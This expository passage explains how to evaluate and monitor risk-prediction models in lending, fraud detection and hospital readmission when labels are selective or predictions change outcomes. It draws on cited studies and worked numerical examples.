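Medical statisticians have long known this problem as verification bias. Patients with a positive screening result usually go on to a definitive test such as a biopsy, while few of those with a negative result do. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

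| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. The last column applies each group's biopsy results to the whole group, a correction that Begg and Greenes proposed. With this correction, recall falls to 57%, or about 67 of 117 cases, and the share of healthy patients with a normal scan rises from 58% to 91%.

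The correction depends on very few patients. Five of the 40 biopsied patients with a normal scan had the disease. If only one had, the corrected recall would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test and the true AUC was 0.75. The middle 95% of corrected AUCs ran from 0.58 to 0.86, about as wide a range as in a study of 100 people who all had the definitive test.

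*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had verification bias their authors hadn't recognised.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies the same difficulty in human decisions such as bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have returned. Judges may also act on things they notice in the courtroom that aren't in the records, so released and detained defendants can differ even when their files look the same.

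### A worse model with better results

Selection can hide drift. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications a month and approves the 700 with the lowest predicted risk. The model then gets worse at ranking applicants, and the lender, for unrelated reasons, tightens its cutoff and approves only 400.

| Applicants by predicted risk | Would default before | Would default after |
|---|---|---|
| Safest 400 | 4 (1%) | 12 (3%) |
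| Next 300 | 24 (8%) | 46 (15%) |
| Riskiest 300 | 120 (40%) | 90 (30%) |

The default rate among approved loans falls from 4% to 3%, but at the old cutoff it would have risen to 8.3%. The lender can avoid mistaking the fall for an improvement by comparing loans with the same predicted risk, which shows that defaults among the safest 400 have tripled. It still can't tell how the default rate has changed among the riskiest 300.

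Selection can also make a sound model look as if it has drifted. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict whether a blood test would give an abnormal result. The models were meant to advise doctors against ordering tests with predictable results. If doctors follow that advice, only the harder cases get labels. In a simulated deployment, the AUC on those labels was up to 20% below the true figure, although the models hadn't changed. A hospital that relied on the lower figure might withdraw a model that was working as intended.

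### Which measures each kind of selection distorts

Corbin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 cases and a model that gave each one the right probability. They then hid labels in five ways.

| Labels that remain | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.84 | Correct |
| A random half | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 63% | 63% | 63% | 0.68 | Correct |
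| Mostly easy cases | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.91 | Correct |
| All negatives, half the positives | 75% | 61% | 75% | 0.84 | Too high |
| All positives, half the negatives | 75% | 86% | 75% | 0.84 | Too low |

In the hard and easy rows, selection depends only on the inputs. Calibration is still measured correctly because cases with the same inputs have the same chance of a positive outcome, but the other measures average over the wrong mix of cases. In the last two rows, selection depends on the outcome. Recall and AUC are still measured correctly because, unlike precision and calibration, they don't depend on how common positives are. Accuracy is also correct in these rows, but only because the model happened to be equally accurate on positives and negatives.

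A lender that approves loans strictly by score is selecting on inputs, so it can trust a calibration check on the approved loans but not an AUC computed from them. If it counts only resolved loans, it is also selecting on outcomes, because defaults become known before repayments do and are therefore overrepresented.

### Giving the rare labels more weight

Inverse probability weighting lets each labelled case stand for similar cases without labels. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that case $i$ would get a label, and $y_i$ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, then

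$$\text{estimated default rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of applicants, with or without labels.

Suppose the lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants by score, and 28 of them default. Of the 300 it would normally decline, it approves 15 at random, and 6 of them default. The 700 had a 100% chance of a label and get a weight of 1. The 15 had a 5% chance and get a weight of 20. The estimated default rate is

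$$\frac{28 \times 1 + 6 \times 20}{1{,}000} = 14.8\%$$

The same weights give the lender the measures that its approved loans alone could never provide. Here a predicted default means a score above the cutoff:

| | Raw labels | Weighted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 4.8% | 14.8% |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 79.2% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | 18% | 81% |

The raw labels make the model look accurate but nearly useless at finding defaulters. In fact it identifies about four in five of them.

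The weighted estimate is noisy, because 15 people stand for 300. Its standard error is about

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{15}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points, so the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 22%. Four months of random approvals would halve the standard error to 1.9 points.

### Why some decisions have to be random

Weighting requires positivity, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each decision. For the lender, the decision that matters is approval:

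$$P(\text{approved} \mid X = x) > 0 \quad \text{for every kind of applicant } x$$

If the lender always declines applicants above its cutoff, their chance of a label is zero, so their weight is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. The lender's records would be the same whether 10% or 40% of these applicants would have defaulted, so the lender lacks the data needed to check the model. Retraining doesn't solve this, because a group that the model wrongly rates as risky never gets loans, and the new training data therefore has no repayments from that group to correct the rating.

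Human experts can create the same gap in the labels by always agreeing about certain cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling the gap by using those consistent decisions to add cases to the training data, where the consistency seems to come from expertise. This may help train a model, but using it for monitoring would require assuming that the experts are still right.

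Exceptions help only if the lender knows why it made them. Suppose loan officers approve 15 declined applicants who seem trustworthy in person, rather than 15 chosen at random, and only 2 of them default. The same weighting gives an estimated default rate of (28 + 2 × 20)/1,000, or 6.8%, less than half the true rate. The officers' impressions aren't in the data, so no weight based on the data can correct for them.

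In Corbin and colleagues' remedy, when the model would advise against a blood test, the software withholds that advice at random in, say, 5% of cases, and the analyst gives the results of those tests a weight of 20. If a doctor sees the advice and orders the test anyway, the analyst treats the result as missing, because the doctor's reasons may not be in the record. In the simulations, the weighted AUC matched the true AUC on average at every alert threshold, but it became noisier when the software withheld advice less often.

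Random approvals cost a lender more than an extra blood test costs a hospital. The lender can reduce its losses by choosing more of them from just above the cutoff, but this makes the estimate less precise. Suppose half of the declined applicants are near the cutoff and default at a rate of 20%, while the other half default at 60%. Over two months, approving 15 from each half would produce about 12 defaults and a standard error of 2.4 points. Approving 24 from near the cutoff and 6 from the riskier half would produce about 8 defaults, but the standard error would be 3.2 points.

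### Alternatives to random approvals

When people make the decisions, differences in their leniency can replace some of the randomness. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, works if cases reach decision-makers at random. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. To compare a model with the strict judge at the same release rate, an analyst removes the 20 defendants the model rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. If 9 of those 20 failed to return, the model would have had 9 failures among the remaining 70, instead of the strict judge's 12.

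Contraction works even if the judges relied on information that isn't in the files, but it can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%. A lender could use it if its loan officers differ in strictness, but not if it applies a single automated cutoff. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating an AI system with data from the decision process it is meant to improve.

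Reject inference fills in the missing outcomes of declined applicants. The simplest version uses the predictions of a model trained on approved loans. A better one looks up how declined applicants repaid other lenders. In *Combating Sampling Bias*, Liao, Wang and colleagues did this at the software company Intuit, using credit bureau records. For loans that Intuit had made itself, the bureau records matched Intuit's own 97% of the time. But only 9% of the loans were bad in at least one set of records, and the two sets conflicted on a third of those. Bureau records also lack outcomes for people whom every lender turned down.

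Worst-case bounds need no assumption about the declined applicants. The overall default rate is 2.8% if none of the 300 would default and 32.8% if all of them would. Assuming that declined applicants are at least as risky as approved ones raises the lower limit only to 4%.

| Approach | What it assumes | Cost or limit | Would it reveal a change among declined applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random approvals | A known, non-zero chance of approval for everyone | Losses on bad loans, and a wait for them to mature | Yes, slowly |
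| Differences between decision-makers | Random assignment, and officers who differ in strictness | Needs human decisions | Only among applicants whom lenient officers approve |
| Reject inference from model scores | Patterns among approved applicants also hold for declined ones | Cheap | No |
| Reject inference from bureau records | People repay other lenders as they would have repaid this one | Data fees, and no records for some applicants | Partly |
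| Worst-case bounds | Nothing | A range too wide for most decisions | No |

### A test on 1,967 random loans

Few lenders have the data to check these methods. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,967 small loans that the Spanish business of Monedo, an online lender, approved at random. It counts a loan as bad if the borrower was at least three months behind, which was true of 66% of the random loans and 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the normal way.

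The published figures aren't quite consistent. The dataset also contains 18,047 declined applications. Even if all of them would have gone bad, the overall bad rate would be only 58%, so the random loans can't represent that mix of applicants. The random loans are consistent with Monedo's usual approval rate of 20% to 40% if roughly three-quarters or more of declined applicants would have gone bad.

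Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to test a form of reject inference designed for evaluation, which they call Bayesian evaluation:

1. Take the probability of default that an existing model gives each declined applicant.
2. Draw a random outcome for each of them with that probability.
3. Score the new model on the approved applicants' real outcomes and the declined applicants' drawn ones.
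4. Repeat the draw many times and average the scores.

The table shows the typical error of each method's estimates. The last column is for estimates of the bad-loan rate if the lender approved the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Method | Error in AUC | Error in bad-loan rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use approved loans only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Weight approved loans to resemble all applicants | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
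| Doubly robust estimate | Not available | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Weighting barely helped, probably because some kinds of applicants appear only among those declined, which violates the positivity assumption. The doubly robust method combines weights with a model of the missing errors. Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt it heavily for credit data.

Bayesian evaluation did well here, but less well in simulations where the true bad-loan rate was about 21%. The estimate from approved loans alone was 1.4%, and the Bayesian method removed only about half of the error. A lender can use the method to choose between models, but not to detect concept drift among people it declines, because the method takes their outcomes from an existing model's probabilities.

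Reject inference brought smaller gains when the researchers used it to train models. A model trained without declined applicants had an AUC of 0.798 on the random loans, and the best method raised this to 0.817. Treating every declined applicant as a bad borrower lowered it to 0.668. At Intuit, Liao and colleagues' best method raised the AUC from 0.737 to 0.740. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better evaluation is worth about $29 on a $375 loan and better training about $3, if the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. These estimates depend on assumed interest rates and loan sizes, but they suggest that a lender gains more from knowing how good its model is than from trying to correct its training data.

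### Fraud alerts and late disputes

*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) describes how labels in fraud detection are selective at first and more complete later. Each day a model ranks the transactions, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest few, so labels for those transactions arrive quickly. Labels for the others arrive only after customers have had time to report fraud, and the bank then assumes that every undisputed payment was genuine.

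The investigators' feedback and the delayed labels describe different populations. Frauds are usually less than 1% of all transactions, but they may be half of those that investigators check. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, then averaged their probabilities. On two real datasets, this gave investigators substantially more precise alerts than training one model on the pooled labels, where the few checked cases had little influence. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a later paper by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, extends the work to more than 75 million transactions over three years.

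A monitor should also keep the two sets separate. Suppose investigators check 100 alerts a day and find 50 frauds, while another 50 go unnoticed. Precision and recall are both 50%. Then criminals start committing 100 more frauds a day with a new scheme that the model scores as safe. Investigators still find 50 frauds in 100 alerts, so the quick feedback shows no change, although recall has fallen to 25%. The bank learns of the new frauds when customers report them, and it records any fraud that customers overlook as a genuine payment.

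Checking random transactions would reveal the new scheme sooner but find much less fraud. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, 100 random checks a day would find an average of one fraud every two days, while 100 alerts a day find 50. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues write that asking investigators to check many uninteresting transactions wouldn't be acceptable. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests a compromise using multi-armed bandits, algorithms that mostly choose the cases that look most profitable to check but also choose some others to learn from.

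### When the applicants change too

A team may also have to deal with selective labels and a changing population at once. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate how a model will perform in a new population without labels, using data from an old population in which only some cases have labels. The basic version multiplies two weights:

$$\text{expected loss} = E_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(X)}{p_{\text{old}}(X)} \cdot \frac{D}{\pi(X)} \cdot L\right]$$

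Here $L$ is the model's loss on a case, such as 1 for an error, $D$ is 1 if the case has a label, and $\pi(X)$ is the chance of a label. The first weight corrects for covariate shift and the second for selection. The lender's advertising campaign made self-employed applicants 2.5 times as common, so a self-employed person whom the lender had approved at random would get a weight of 2.5 × 20, or 50.

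Large weights make the estimate unstable. Ulichney and Coston therefore also train a model to predict the loss, average its predictions over the new population, and use the weighted labels only to correct that average. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the loss model and the weights, so when both errors are small, the bias is much smaller.

They tested this on intensive care records, using one hospital as the old population and three with different patients as the new ones. They simulated the outcomes so that the true answer was known, and made labels rarer for older patients, who were at higher risk. Correcting for both covariate shift and selection gave the least bias in all three hospitals. Correcting only for covariate shift overestimated the model's error, and the overestimate grew as selection became stronger. Correcting only for selection gave biased estimates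 wherever the patients differed. In two of the three hospitals, though, one of these simpler methods did about as well on total error as correcting for both.

The combined method assumes that $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in both populations, and that nothing unrecorded affects both the outcome and the chance of a label. The data can't confirm either assumption. When Ulichney and Coston violated them in further simulations, every method they tried became increasingly biased.

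Estimates from new random approvals don't depend on $P(Y\mid X)$ staying constant, because the outcomes come from the current population, but they are slow to reveal a change. Suppose the default rate among the lender's declined applicants rises from 40% to 50%. With 15 random approvals a month, the lender would need about a year of approvals for the rise to reach 2.75 standard errors, as in the earlier example of approved loans. The last of those loans would take another year to mature, so the alarm would come around month 24.

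## How is performance measured when the prediction changes the outcome?

A lender never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. A hospital learns whether each patient it discharges comes back, but this label can be misleading because staff may have acted on the model's prediction and changed the outcome.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and 40% of them would return without extra care. Nurses visit all 100 at home, which halves the risk, so 20 return. The model's observed precision is 20%, although it was right about the patients' risk. Later the nurses become too busy to act on the flags, and precision rises to 40% with no change in the model or the patients.

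A change in staff behaviour can also hide real damage to the model:

| What happened | Untreated risk of flagged patients | Patients visited | Patients who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 40% | 100 | 20 |
| Nurses ignore the flags | 40% | 0 | 40 |
| The model gets worse | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| The model gets worse and nurses ignore the flags | 20% | 0 | 20 |

Observed precision is 20% both at launch and in the last row, where the model picks patients with half the risk.

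### Two possible outcomes for every patient

Write $A$ for the decision, with 1 for a visit and 0 for none. Each patient then has two *potential outcomes*: $Y(1)$ is what would happen after a visit, and $Y(0)$ is what would happen without one. The hospital observes only the outcome of the decision it took:

$$Y = Y(A)$$

If a nurse visits a patient, the hospital will never learn $Y(0)$ for that patient, because nobody can both have and not have a visit after the same discharge. Waiting doesn't help, and neither does an audit, since a reviewer could only guess what would have happened. (Selective labels are a special case. For the lender, $Y(1)$ is the outcome of an approved loan, and declining the applicant leaves it unknown.)

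Precision can therefore mean two things. At launch,

$$P(Y(0)=1 \mid \text{flagged}) = 40\%, \qquad P(Y=1 \mid \text{flagged}) = 20\%$$

The 20% is useful to a hospital that wants to know how many flagged patients still come back. But it depends on the nurses' behaviour and the benefit of a visit as well as the model's accuracy, so only the 40% shows whether the model still finds the right patients.

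### Predictions that prevent themselves or come true

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes two directions performativity can take. The readmission model is an example of self-defeating feedback, because a warning leads to care that prevents the predicted event. Feedback is self-fulfilling when the prediction helps cause the event. For example, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from patients who a model predicts will die.

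Self-defeating feedback makes a good model look bad, and self-fulfilling feedback does the opposite. As an example of self-fulfilling feedback, suppose a model predicts death for 100 patients, 60 of whom would die with full treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment because of the predictions, and 98 die. Observed precision is 98%, so no monitor of observed errors would raise an alarm, although 38 of the patients who died would have lived with full treatment.

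Predictions can also change the inputs. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care might exaggerate their symptoms before discharge.

Retraining on the altered outcomes makes things worse. If the hospital retrains the readmission model on its first year of data, the new model assigns the 100 patients a 20% risk. With a cutoff of 30%, it no longer flags them, so they get no visits, and 40% are readmitted. The next retraining restores the flags, and the cycle repeats.

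Much of the theory is therefore about finding a *performatively stable* model, one that would not change if retrained on the data it produces. But a stable model can still lead to poor decisions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient with a 50% risk if untreated and 10% if treated. If doctors match the strength of treatment to the predicted risk, the model could settle on a prediction of 30%, because that prediction leads to mild treatment, which leaves the patient with a 30% risk. The model would pass a calibration check, although stronger treatment would have reduced the risk further.

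### Three standards for a readmission model

Monitoring has received little attention in this literature. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, knew of only one earlier work on monitoring under performativity, their own. They consider a model that predicts two readmission risks for each patient, $f(x,1)$ with a follow-up appointment and $f(x,0)$ without one. They compare three standards a hospital could hold the model to.

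**Average predictive values.** The positive predictive value is another name for precision. The negative predictive value is the share of patients predicted to stay out of hospital who do. Under this standard, both must stay above set limits for each decision $a$:

$$P\big(Y(a)=v \mid \hat y(X,a)=v\big) \ge c_{av}$$

where $\hat y(x,a)$ is the predicted outcome and $v$ is 1 for a readmission and 0 for none. If the hospital uses a weighted lottery to decide who gets an appointment, it can monitor a CUSUM chart with inverse probability weights:

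$$C_t = \max_{\tau,a,v}\;\sum_{i=\tau}^{t}\left(c_{av} - \frac{\mathbf 1[Y_i=v,\,A_i=a]}{p_i}\right)\mathbf 1[\hat y(X_i,a)=v]$$

Here $p_i$ is patient $i$'s chance of receiving the decision they got. The maximum runs over every possible starting point $\tau$ because nobody knows when a change began.

Suppose the lottery gives each of the 100 flagged patients an 80% chance of a visit. About 20 get no visit, and 8 of them return. Each of the 8 counts as 1/0.2, or five, patients, so the estimated precision without visits is 40%, which is correct. The standard error is about 14 points. A 50% chance of a visit would reduce it to 8 points, but 30 more patients would get no visit.

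A hospital that doesn't want a lottery can estimate the chances $p_i$ from its records. It then needs positivity, meaning that every kind of patient sometimes gets each decision. It also needs *conditional exchangeability*:

$$Y(a) \perp A \mid X, Z, \text{past data}$$

where $Z$ covers recorded influences on staff other than the patient, such as how well the model has done recently. Given all this, the decision must carry no further information about the potential outcomes. The condition fails if nurses choose patients who look frail in ways that nobody records. The hospital also needs a preliminary period to learn how staff respond to the model. Positivity is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because staff who trust it treat nearly everyone it flags.

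**Subgroup predictive values.** This standard sets separate limits for named groups of patients. The statistic is the same sum, restricted to one group and multiplied by a weight, and the chart tracks the largest result across groups. Weights can stop noisy groups from dominating, and the hospital can leave out groups in which almost everyone gets the same decision. The chart can detect damage confined to one group. However, the hospital needs enough data to set a limit for each group, and testing more groups requires a higher alarm threshold.

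**No overconfidence in any group.** Under the strictest standard, no predicted risk may be more extreme than the true risk by more than a tolerance $\delta$:

$$s(x,a)\,\big(f(x,a) - P(Y(a)=1\mid x)\big) \le \delta$$

where $s$ is +1 for predictions above 50% and −1 for those below. The statistic is

$$C_t = \max_{\tau,k}\; w_k\sum_{i=\tau}^{t}\Big[s_i\big(f(X_i,A_i)-Y_i\big)-\delta\Big]\,\mathbf 1[X_i\in S_k]$$

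where $S_k$ is a group of patients and $w_k$ its weight. The chart compares each outcome with the predicted risk *for the decision that the patient received*. In the opening example, the model would predict a 20% risk with a visit and 40% without. If the nurses visit, 20 returns match the prediction, and if they ignore the flags, 40 returns match it too. The chart stays quiet in both cases, as it should. If visited patients started to return at a rate of 30%, a chart with a two-point tolerance would rise by an average of 0.08 per patient.

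This statistic divides by no probabilities, so it doesn't need positivity to control false alarms:

| Standard | Assumptions with a lottery | Assumptions without a lottery | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Positivity, which the lottery guarantees | Positivity and conditional exchangeability | Without a lottery, a preliminary period |
| Subgroup predictive values | Positivity, which the lottery guarantees | Positivity and conditional exchangeability | Limits for each group and, without a lottery, a preliminary period |
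| No overconfidence | None | Conditional exchangeability | A tolerance, a list of groups, and a well-calibrated model at the start |

The overconfidence chart is harder to interpret than a fall in precision, and an alarm may only mean that the model was badly calibrated for some small group from the beginning. The chart also detects errors in only one direction. If the untreated risk of the flagged patients falls from 40% to 20%, the model's prediction of 40% is much too high, but it doesn't count as overconfident because it is closer to 50% than the true risk is. The chart therefore raises no alarm. A hospital that wanted to detect this would have to test for errors in both directions.

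### Twelve simulated changes

Feng and colleagues compared the three standards in a simulation, with and without a lottery, and added an unadjusted chart that ignored the effect of treatment. They trained a random forest on 5,000 artificial patients and then left it unchanged. Each chart had a false alarm rate of 10% over 4,000 time points, with one new patient at each point. The tolerance was two percentage points.

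In the version without a lottery, simulated clinicians followed the model closely. If the model predicted that an appointment would lower a patient's risk by 50 points, the patient had a 95% chance of getting one. With the lottery, which was also weighted towards the model's recommendation, the same patient had a 73% chance.

At time 500, the true risks changed suddenly. The twelve settings combined three factors:

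- The change affected outcomes either with or without an appointment.
- It affected all patients, a group that the charts tracked (40% of patients), or a group that the charts didn't track (35%).
- It moved the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points.

The unadjusted chart was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, but this was partly luck, because observed precision had already dropped when the model went into use. In other settings it was among the slowest.

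The overconfidence chart was consistently the most powerful of the adjusted charts. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Either average or subgroup predictive values ranked second, depending on how many patients the change affected and whether the charts tracked the right group.

The lottery sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment but slowed it when the change affected those without one. The slowdown occurred because the lottery left fewer patients without an appointment than the clinicians had. The lottery made little difference to the overconfidence chart. Feng and colleagues conclude that this chart, without a lottery, is a reasonable choice for the readmission model.

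The simulation favoured that result because every simulated change moved the true risks towards 50%, which makes a model overconfident, and overconfidence is the error that the winning chart detects. A change in the other direction wouldn't have triggered it. Two other choices worked against that result. The researchers set the alarm thresholds for predictive values so that those charts were more sensitive than usual, and they assumed that the hospital knew precisely how clinicians respond to the model. They didn't test what happens when clinicians act on unrecorded information, which is probably the greater risk in a real hospital.

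### Monitoring only the untreated patients

A simpler approach is to monitor only the patients who received no extra care, for whom $Y(0)$ is known. This fails for average measures such as overall accuracy, because these patients mostly have low predicted risks. However, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that it can work for *conditional* measures, such as the readmission rate among patients with a predicted risk of 40%. Their method requires one of two conditions to hold.

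One assumption is again conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same values of any other recorded features that influence treatment, the untreated patients must be typical of the whole group.

The alternative allows untreated patients to differ, provided that the difference stays constant over time:

$$E[Y(0)\mid f=q] \;-\; E[Y(0)\mid f=q,\,A=0] \;=\; h(q) \quad\text{at all times}$$

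Suppose nurses visit the frailest of the patients with a 40% predicted risk, so only 34% of the unvisited ones return. If the true untreated risk rises to 50% and the gap stays at six points, the return rate among unvisited patients rises to 44%, and the hospital detects the full ten-point change. But if the nurses notice that the model has become unreliable and rely more on their own judgement, the gap might grow to 16 points. The return rate among unvisited patients would then stay at 34%, and the hospital would see no change. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, detection power fell by 30% when treatment shifted at the same time as risk.

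Under either condition, the limit on false alarms holds without positivity, but a monitor can't detect changes among patients whom staff always treat. In another simulation, Feng and colleagues varied how much clinicians trusted the model. When risks changed most among high-risk patients, excessive trust substantially delayed the alarm, because almost none of those patients remained in the untreated group. Trust made little difference when risks changed equally among high-risk and low-risk patients.

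They also applied the method to records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. Monitoring began in December 2019 with a 20% false alarm rate. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. Possible causes include the pandemic's effect on who had surgery and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. The drug change is a problem for the method because it could have altered which patients went untreated. The study also can't show how well the method works under feedback, because the researchers ran the model on old records and it had never influenced anyone's care.

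### Flipping predictions to find feedback

An ordinary drift detector can't tell whether the model caused the drift. If more low-income people apply to a lender, they may have heard that it approves people like them, or they may simply need money in a recession. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, separate the two with a detector called CheckerBoard, which replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern:

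1. Divide one input into bands and give neighbouring bands opposite predictions. The lender might predict repayment for everyone who earns less than $40,000 and default for everyone else.
2. After a set number of cases, 1,000 by default, swap the predictions.
3. In each of these periods, compare the last 100 cases with the first 100. For each class, record how the shares of right and wrong predictions changed.
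4. After 100,000 cases, use a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

If approvals attract similar applicants, the share of low-income applicants grows while the lender approves them and shrinks after the swap. Changes caused by a recession wouldn't match the timing of the swaps.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested CheckerBoard on artificial data, in which each prediction of a chosen kind made similar cases slightly more or less common. These are the shares of 50 runs in which it reported feedback:

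| Strength of the feedback | Self-defeating feedback | Self-fulfilling feedback in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

Detection was nearly perfect on real water-quality and loan data with added feedback, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed at every feedback strength on card payment data, in which only 0.17% of payments were fraudulent.

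Across all the experiments, CheckerBoard falsely reported feedback in 0% to 20% of runs. The paper calls this low, but the test's significance level was 1%, so even with a separate test for each of two classes, only about 2% of runs should have produced a false alarm. One possible cause is that the test treats the shares of right and wrong predictions as independent, although they always add up to one. This alone would raise each test's false alarm rate from 1% to about 7%.

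CheckerBoard still worked under sudden drift from other causes unless the drift occurred more often than the swaps. Slow drift could still make its results wrong if a cluster of cases happened to move from one band to another during a period. It also worked less well alongside a model that created its own feedback, even when that model handled only a quarter of the cases. When ADWIN monitored such a model, it detected all but the weakest feedback and did better than CheckerBoard, though it can't identify the cause of a change. DDM never raised an alarm because it detects only rising errors, and the feedback didn't increase the model's errors.

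A lender with 1,000 applications a month would need more than eight years to collect 100,000 cases. During that time, it would approve and decline people without regard to their risk and have no labels for those it declined. The method seems better suited to online services, where cases are plentiful and a wrong prediction does little harm.

### Random predictions before deployment

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a simpler test that needs no trained model. The method, OPAB, gives each case one of two predictions at random, lets people act on it, and uses a chi-square test to compare outcomes between the two prediction groups. The assignment has to be random because predictions from a doctor or model would put different kinds of patients in each group, and their outcomes would differ even if predictions had no effect.

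If the outcome occurs at rate $\alpha_0$ after one prediction and $\alpha_1$ after the other, the paper's estimate of the number of cases needed in each group is

$$N = \chi^2_{\text{crit}}\;\frac{2\,\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two rates and $\chi^2_{\text{crit}}$ is 3.84 for a 5% test. In the hospital example, 40% of patients return without a flag and 20% with one, so the formula gives 41 patients per group. That is too few for a reliable test. The formula finds the sample size at which a typical result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, the hospital would need about twice as many patients.

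Detection quickly becomes impractical as effects get smaller. If a flag lowered the rate from 20% to 19%, the formula would give about 12,000 patients per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of cases a team can collect.

A test of OPAB used data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Position was treated as the prediction and a click as the outcome, although an item's position isn't really a prediction of whether someone will click on it. On the full data, OPAB found that position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but it found no sign of an effect in the women's (p = 0.87). In random samples of the men's data, it detected the effect 9% of the time with 10,000 cases and 52% with 100,000. In samples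 of the women's data, it reported an effect at most 4% of the time. Because the full-data results also came from OPAB, these rates show how it behaves with fewer cases, not whether its results are correct.

A positive result shows that predictions affect outcomes on average. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a warning that helps some patients and harms others could leave the average unchanged. The method doesn't account for label delay, so a lender would have to wait a year for the result. A test before deployment also can't fully predict the feedback after deployment, because staff may trust the model more or less than they trusted the random predictions.

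### The cost of a hold-out group

Assigning random predictions means acting on some that are known to be worthless. A less drastic option is a *hold-out group* of patients whom staff treat without seeing the model's scores. The hospital can compute the scores later and compare them with the outcomes, which the model hasn't influenced. If it chooses the group at random, it can also measure how much the model helps the other patients.

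Even so, withholding flags harms some patients. Suppose the hospital withholds them for ten of the 100 high-risk patients each month, and none of the ten gets a visit. After ten months it has 100 outcomes and can estimate the untreated risk of 40% with a standard error of 4.9 points, which is just precise enough to detect a fall to 30%. If visits halve the risk, 20 of those 100 patients will have returned to hospital when a visit would have prevented it.

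Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat the size of the group as a trade-off. They designed hold-out groups mainly for retraining, where a larger group gives a better model but deprives more people of its benefit. With $n$ people held out of a total of $N$, the expected cost is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where $k_1$ is the cost per person without the model and $k_2(n)$ is the cost per person with a model trained on $n$ cases. They applied this to a model that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, their two methods of calculation put the best size at 10,271 and 13,313, or about 3% of the women. Both methods predicted about 8,170 cases of pre-eclampsia in total. The paper's figures imply at most a few dozen extra cases among the women held out. These estimates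 rely on synthetic data, because the original patient records weren't public.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace a hold-out group. The 2022 method can still use untreated patients for monitoring, because a monitor only has to detect a change, and a constant gap between treated and untreated patients cancels out. The gap does matter for retraining, where the model has to learn the risk itself. A model retrained on the unvisited patients in the earlier example would learn a risk of 34% when the true figure is 40%.

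A hold-out group can also become contaminated. Doctors who have used the model for years may have learned which patients it flags, and may treat similar patients in the hold-out group the same way even without a score. Holding out whole hospitals or clinics reduces this problem.

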